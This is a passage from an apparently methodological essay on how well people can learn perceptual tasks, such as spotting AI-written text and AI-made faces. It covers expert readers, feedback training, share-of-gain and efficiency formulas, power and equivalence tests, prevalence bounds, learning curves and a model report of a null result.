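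### The best people anyone has found

A person who does a task well proves that the task is humanly possible, as Zue did with spectrograms. Russell and colleagues found such people almost by accident when they hired five freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers, who did not use language models for writing, detected 57% of the AI-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. They were confident in their answers but close to guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and all of them did about as well.

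These five frequent users then read four more batches of 60 articles. Some of the AI-written articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which also date from 2024. In one batch the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased, and in another they told o1-pro to avoid the clues in the guidebook. Nobody told the readers which answers were right. The table gives the share of AI-written articles each reader detected and the share of all human-written articles each reader wrongly flagged.

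| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding clues | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

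The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but that is a ceiling for a group. The best single reader was right about 96% of the time. Reader 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which worked until o1-pro began to use them. A ceiling for detecting AI-written text therefore has to specify which model wrote the text, and these results may not hold for models released since.

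The study can't show that using chatbots made these people good at the task. They wrote and edited for a living, and people who are already good at judging prose may be drawn to such work. Selecting the best performers also risks selecting lucky ones, but the later batches make luck unlikely here. Researchers can also select people for their ability at a related task. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional memories for faces detected AI-made faces better than 381 people with ordinary memories for faces.

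### How far feedback moves ordinary readers

Average readers do far worse than the five experts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions such as dating profiles were AI-generated and were right 50 to 52% of the time. It also cites an experiment in which training on text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised accuracy only to about 55%. *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, reports about 59% for 214 people who judged texts in ten genres. Someone who knew only these averages might conclude that people can't do much better.

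Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested whether feedback helps people tell AI-written text from human-written text. GPT-4o continued several hundred Czech texts in the same style. 254 Czech speakers then saw 17 pairs of excerpts, each about 100 words long, and tried to pick the human-written one in each pair. A random half of the participants were told after each pair whether they had been right. According to a preprint of the study, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people with feedback averaged 65.1% correct and people without it 55.4%.

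The 65.1% is a low estimate of what feedback can achieve, because it includes the first few pairs, when people had hardly any feedback to learn from, and because accuracy was still rising at the end. Many participants began with false beliefs, for example that AI-written text is stiff, and without feedback they made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Milička and colleagues mention an earlier study in which feedback brought no improvement, but they found few details of how it had worked.

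Training studies from 2026 have mostly used pictures. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, report that teaching people to look for visual flaws had been largely ineffective, so they taught people to attend to the overall impression a face makes. For example, AI-made faces tend to look less emotional. This worked for faces made by a program called StyleGAN, but the researchers have not yet tested faces from other programs, according to University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes another study, in which the benefit of a short training programme lasted at least 20 days. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, raised the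 accuracy of 32 analysts by 9 points from 72% (95% interval 3 to 15 points). Evidently, the failure of lessons about visual flaws had not shown how well people could learn to detect AI-made faces.

### The share of the attainable gain

A simple formula relates a score to its ceiling:

share of attainable gain = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

After the lesson on retinal photographs, people picked the man's eye in 66% of pairs. Yamashita and colleagues' formula, which used seven named measurements, had an AUC of 0.779, so it would be right for 77.9% of pairs. If that is the ceiling, people achieved (66 − 50) / (77.9 − 50), or about 57%, of the possible gain over chance.

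The 57% is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different datasets and use different features. The ceiling is also imprecise because it comes from only 112 people. A rough 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.69 to 0.86, which would put the share from 82% down to 44%. A fair comparison would apply the formula to the same pairs that people judged.

Efficiency is much lower than the share for the same scores. Scores of 66% and 77.9% correspond to d′ values of 0.58 and 1.09, so efficiency, the square of their ratio, is 29%. Both figures are correct, but the share compares right answers while efficiency compares the information behind them, so a report has to state which it gives.

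A share above 100% of the attainable gain means that the ceiling was too low. With the professional chick sexers' score as the ceiling, the instructed novices achieved 155%.

### When a test finds nothing

A ceiling shows how much people could have gained, but a study may be too small to detect what they did gain. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It is one part of teaching power, which also depends on whether the lesson works. Suppose a lesson raises the average score from 50% to 55%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level has a 56% chance of detecting the gain with 20 learners and an 83% chance with 40. If the smaller study finds no significant gain, a true gain of 5 points is still quite possible.

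An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. The researchers decide beforehand what counts as large enough, say 5 points above or below 50%, and then calculate a 90% interval for the average. If 40 learners average 51%, the interval runs from about 48% to 54%, which is entirely between 45% and 55%, so the study excludes an average gain of 5 points. If 20 learners average 51%, the interval reaches 55.6%, and the study cannot exclude a gain of that size.

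This method strengthens the null result in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026). Participants made 2,318 judgments about whether a person or a language model had written a piece of news. Their average ratings of the two kinds of text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (p = 0.38), and the paper concludes that people can't tell them apart. A p-value of 0.38 doesn't justify that conclusion, but the published figures imply a 90% interval of about −0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations. Even at the upper end, a reader shown one text of each kind would correctly pick the machine-written one only 53% of the time.

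This interval assumes the judgments were independent, which is doubtful because people made several each. The paper also gives a minimum of five judgments per person, which is impossible if 1,054 people made 2,318 in all. The null result applies only to average accuracy. People who were more familiar with fake news were more accurate (r = 0.35), so some participants could probably tell the texts apart better than others.

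A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose a learner gets 52 of 100 new items right. Someone who is guessing, with a true accuracy of 50%, is about 1,100 times as likely to get this exact score as someone with a true accuracy of 70%, but only 1.1 times as likely as someone with a true accuracy of 55%. The score is therefore very strong evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one, so researchers have to state which effect size they tested.

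None of these methods measures the quality of the lesson, so researchers still have to estimate the teaching power separately.

### How many people could still learn

Even if every learner fails, some people outside the study may be able to learn. If a share p of the population could learn from the lesson, the probability that none of n randomly chosen learners succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

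p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Learners, all of whom failed | Largest share of people who could still learn |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The groups of ten in the patch experiments were therefore too small to show that hardly anyone could learn the rules. The bound rises further if people who can learn the rules sometimes fail the test. If they pass only 60% of the time, the true share of people who can learn could be as high as 43% (26%/0.6) after ten failures.

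The bound also applies only to the kind of people in the sample. If Russell and colleagues had tested a hundred people who never used chatbots for writing and all had failed, they would have learned very little about people who used them every day.

When some learners pass, researchers can estimate the share who have learned instead of only setting an upper limit on it. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose testing each participant separately and using the number who pass to estimate how common the effect is in the population. Suppose 8 of 40 learners pass a test that 5% of guessers would also pass. If everyone who has learned passes, the best estimate of the share is (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 16%. Their method also gives the uncertainty of this estimate. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* warns that studies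 of learning may collect too little data from each person for this approach, because a person can learn something for the first time only once. A longer final test helps by providing more data from each person.

These learners would be easy to miss in a group average. Suppose 50 people take a 40-item test. Five have learned the rule and get 90% right, while the other 45 guess. The average is 54%, the same as if everyone had learned almost nothing. But the five learners would stand out in a list of individual scores, because they would get about 36 right each, and a guesser gets 30 or more right only about once in 900 tests.

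Individual scores also reveal people who are consistently wrong. The preprint by Milička and colleagues describes some such people in the group without feedback. Someone who picks the human-written text in only 3 of 17 pairs can tell the two kinds of text apart about as well as someone who picks it in 14, but has the labels reversed.

### Whether progress has stopped

Learning curves have the same problem. Suppose ten learners each go from guessing to perfect answers in a single step, one after 30 trials, another after 60 and so on. The average score rises by 5 points every 30 trials, although nobody learned gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* makes this criticism of research on rule learning, including earlier work by one of its own authors. Even small groups can be mixed. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* sorted the curves of eight climbers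 and found that four had improved steadily, two or three suddenly and one not at all.

Researchers can see when a person began to learn by plotting the running total of their correct answers. On a two-choice task, the total rises by about one every two trials while the person is guessing, and faster once they find the rule. *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens*, a study of learning in animals, uses a method developed by Gallistel and colleagues to find such changes in slope and test whether they could be due to chance.

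A learning curve that looks flat may be too imprecise to show a rise. If a learner near chance takes two tests of 40 items each, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a real improvement of 10 points can go unnoticed. Tiredness can also cancel out learning. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 items, and people increasingly answered "fake". Researchers should test learners again after a rest before deciding that they have stopped improving.

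When people have to discover a rule, even a precisely flat curve is weak evidence that they never will. In the patch experiments, ten people tried to learn the segment colours in 500 trials each, and none discovered the rule. If each person had the same small chance of finding it on every trial, that chance could still be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence. At that rate, half of all people would find the rule within about 1,160 trials, a little more than twice the 500 that each of the ten had.

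### Reporting a failure

A useful report of a failure states the display, the amount of practice, the aids, the sample and the smallest effect that the data exclude. It also gives a ceiling, so that readers know how much there was to learn. For a lesson on moth wings, with invented numbers, it could read:

"Twenty-five online volunteers each saw 300 labelled photographs of wings on a laptop screen, for three seconds per photograph. They received feedback but had no notes, ruler or stated rule. None then got 65 or more of 100 new wings right. Their average was 51% (90% interval 49% to 53%), and the interval excludes an average gain of more than 3 points over guessing. Up to 11% of such volunteers might still reach 65 with the same lesson. A program trained on the same photographs at the same size got 88 of the 100 new wings right."
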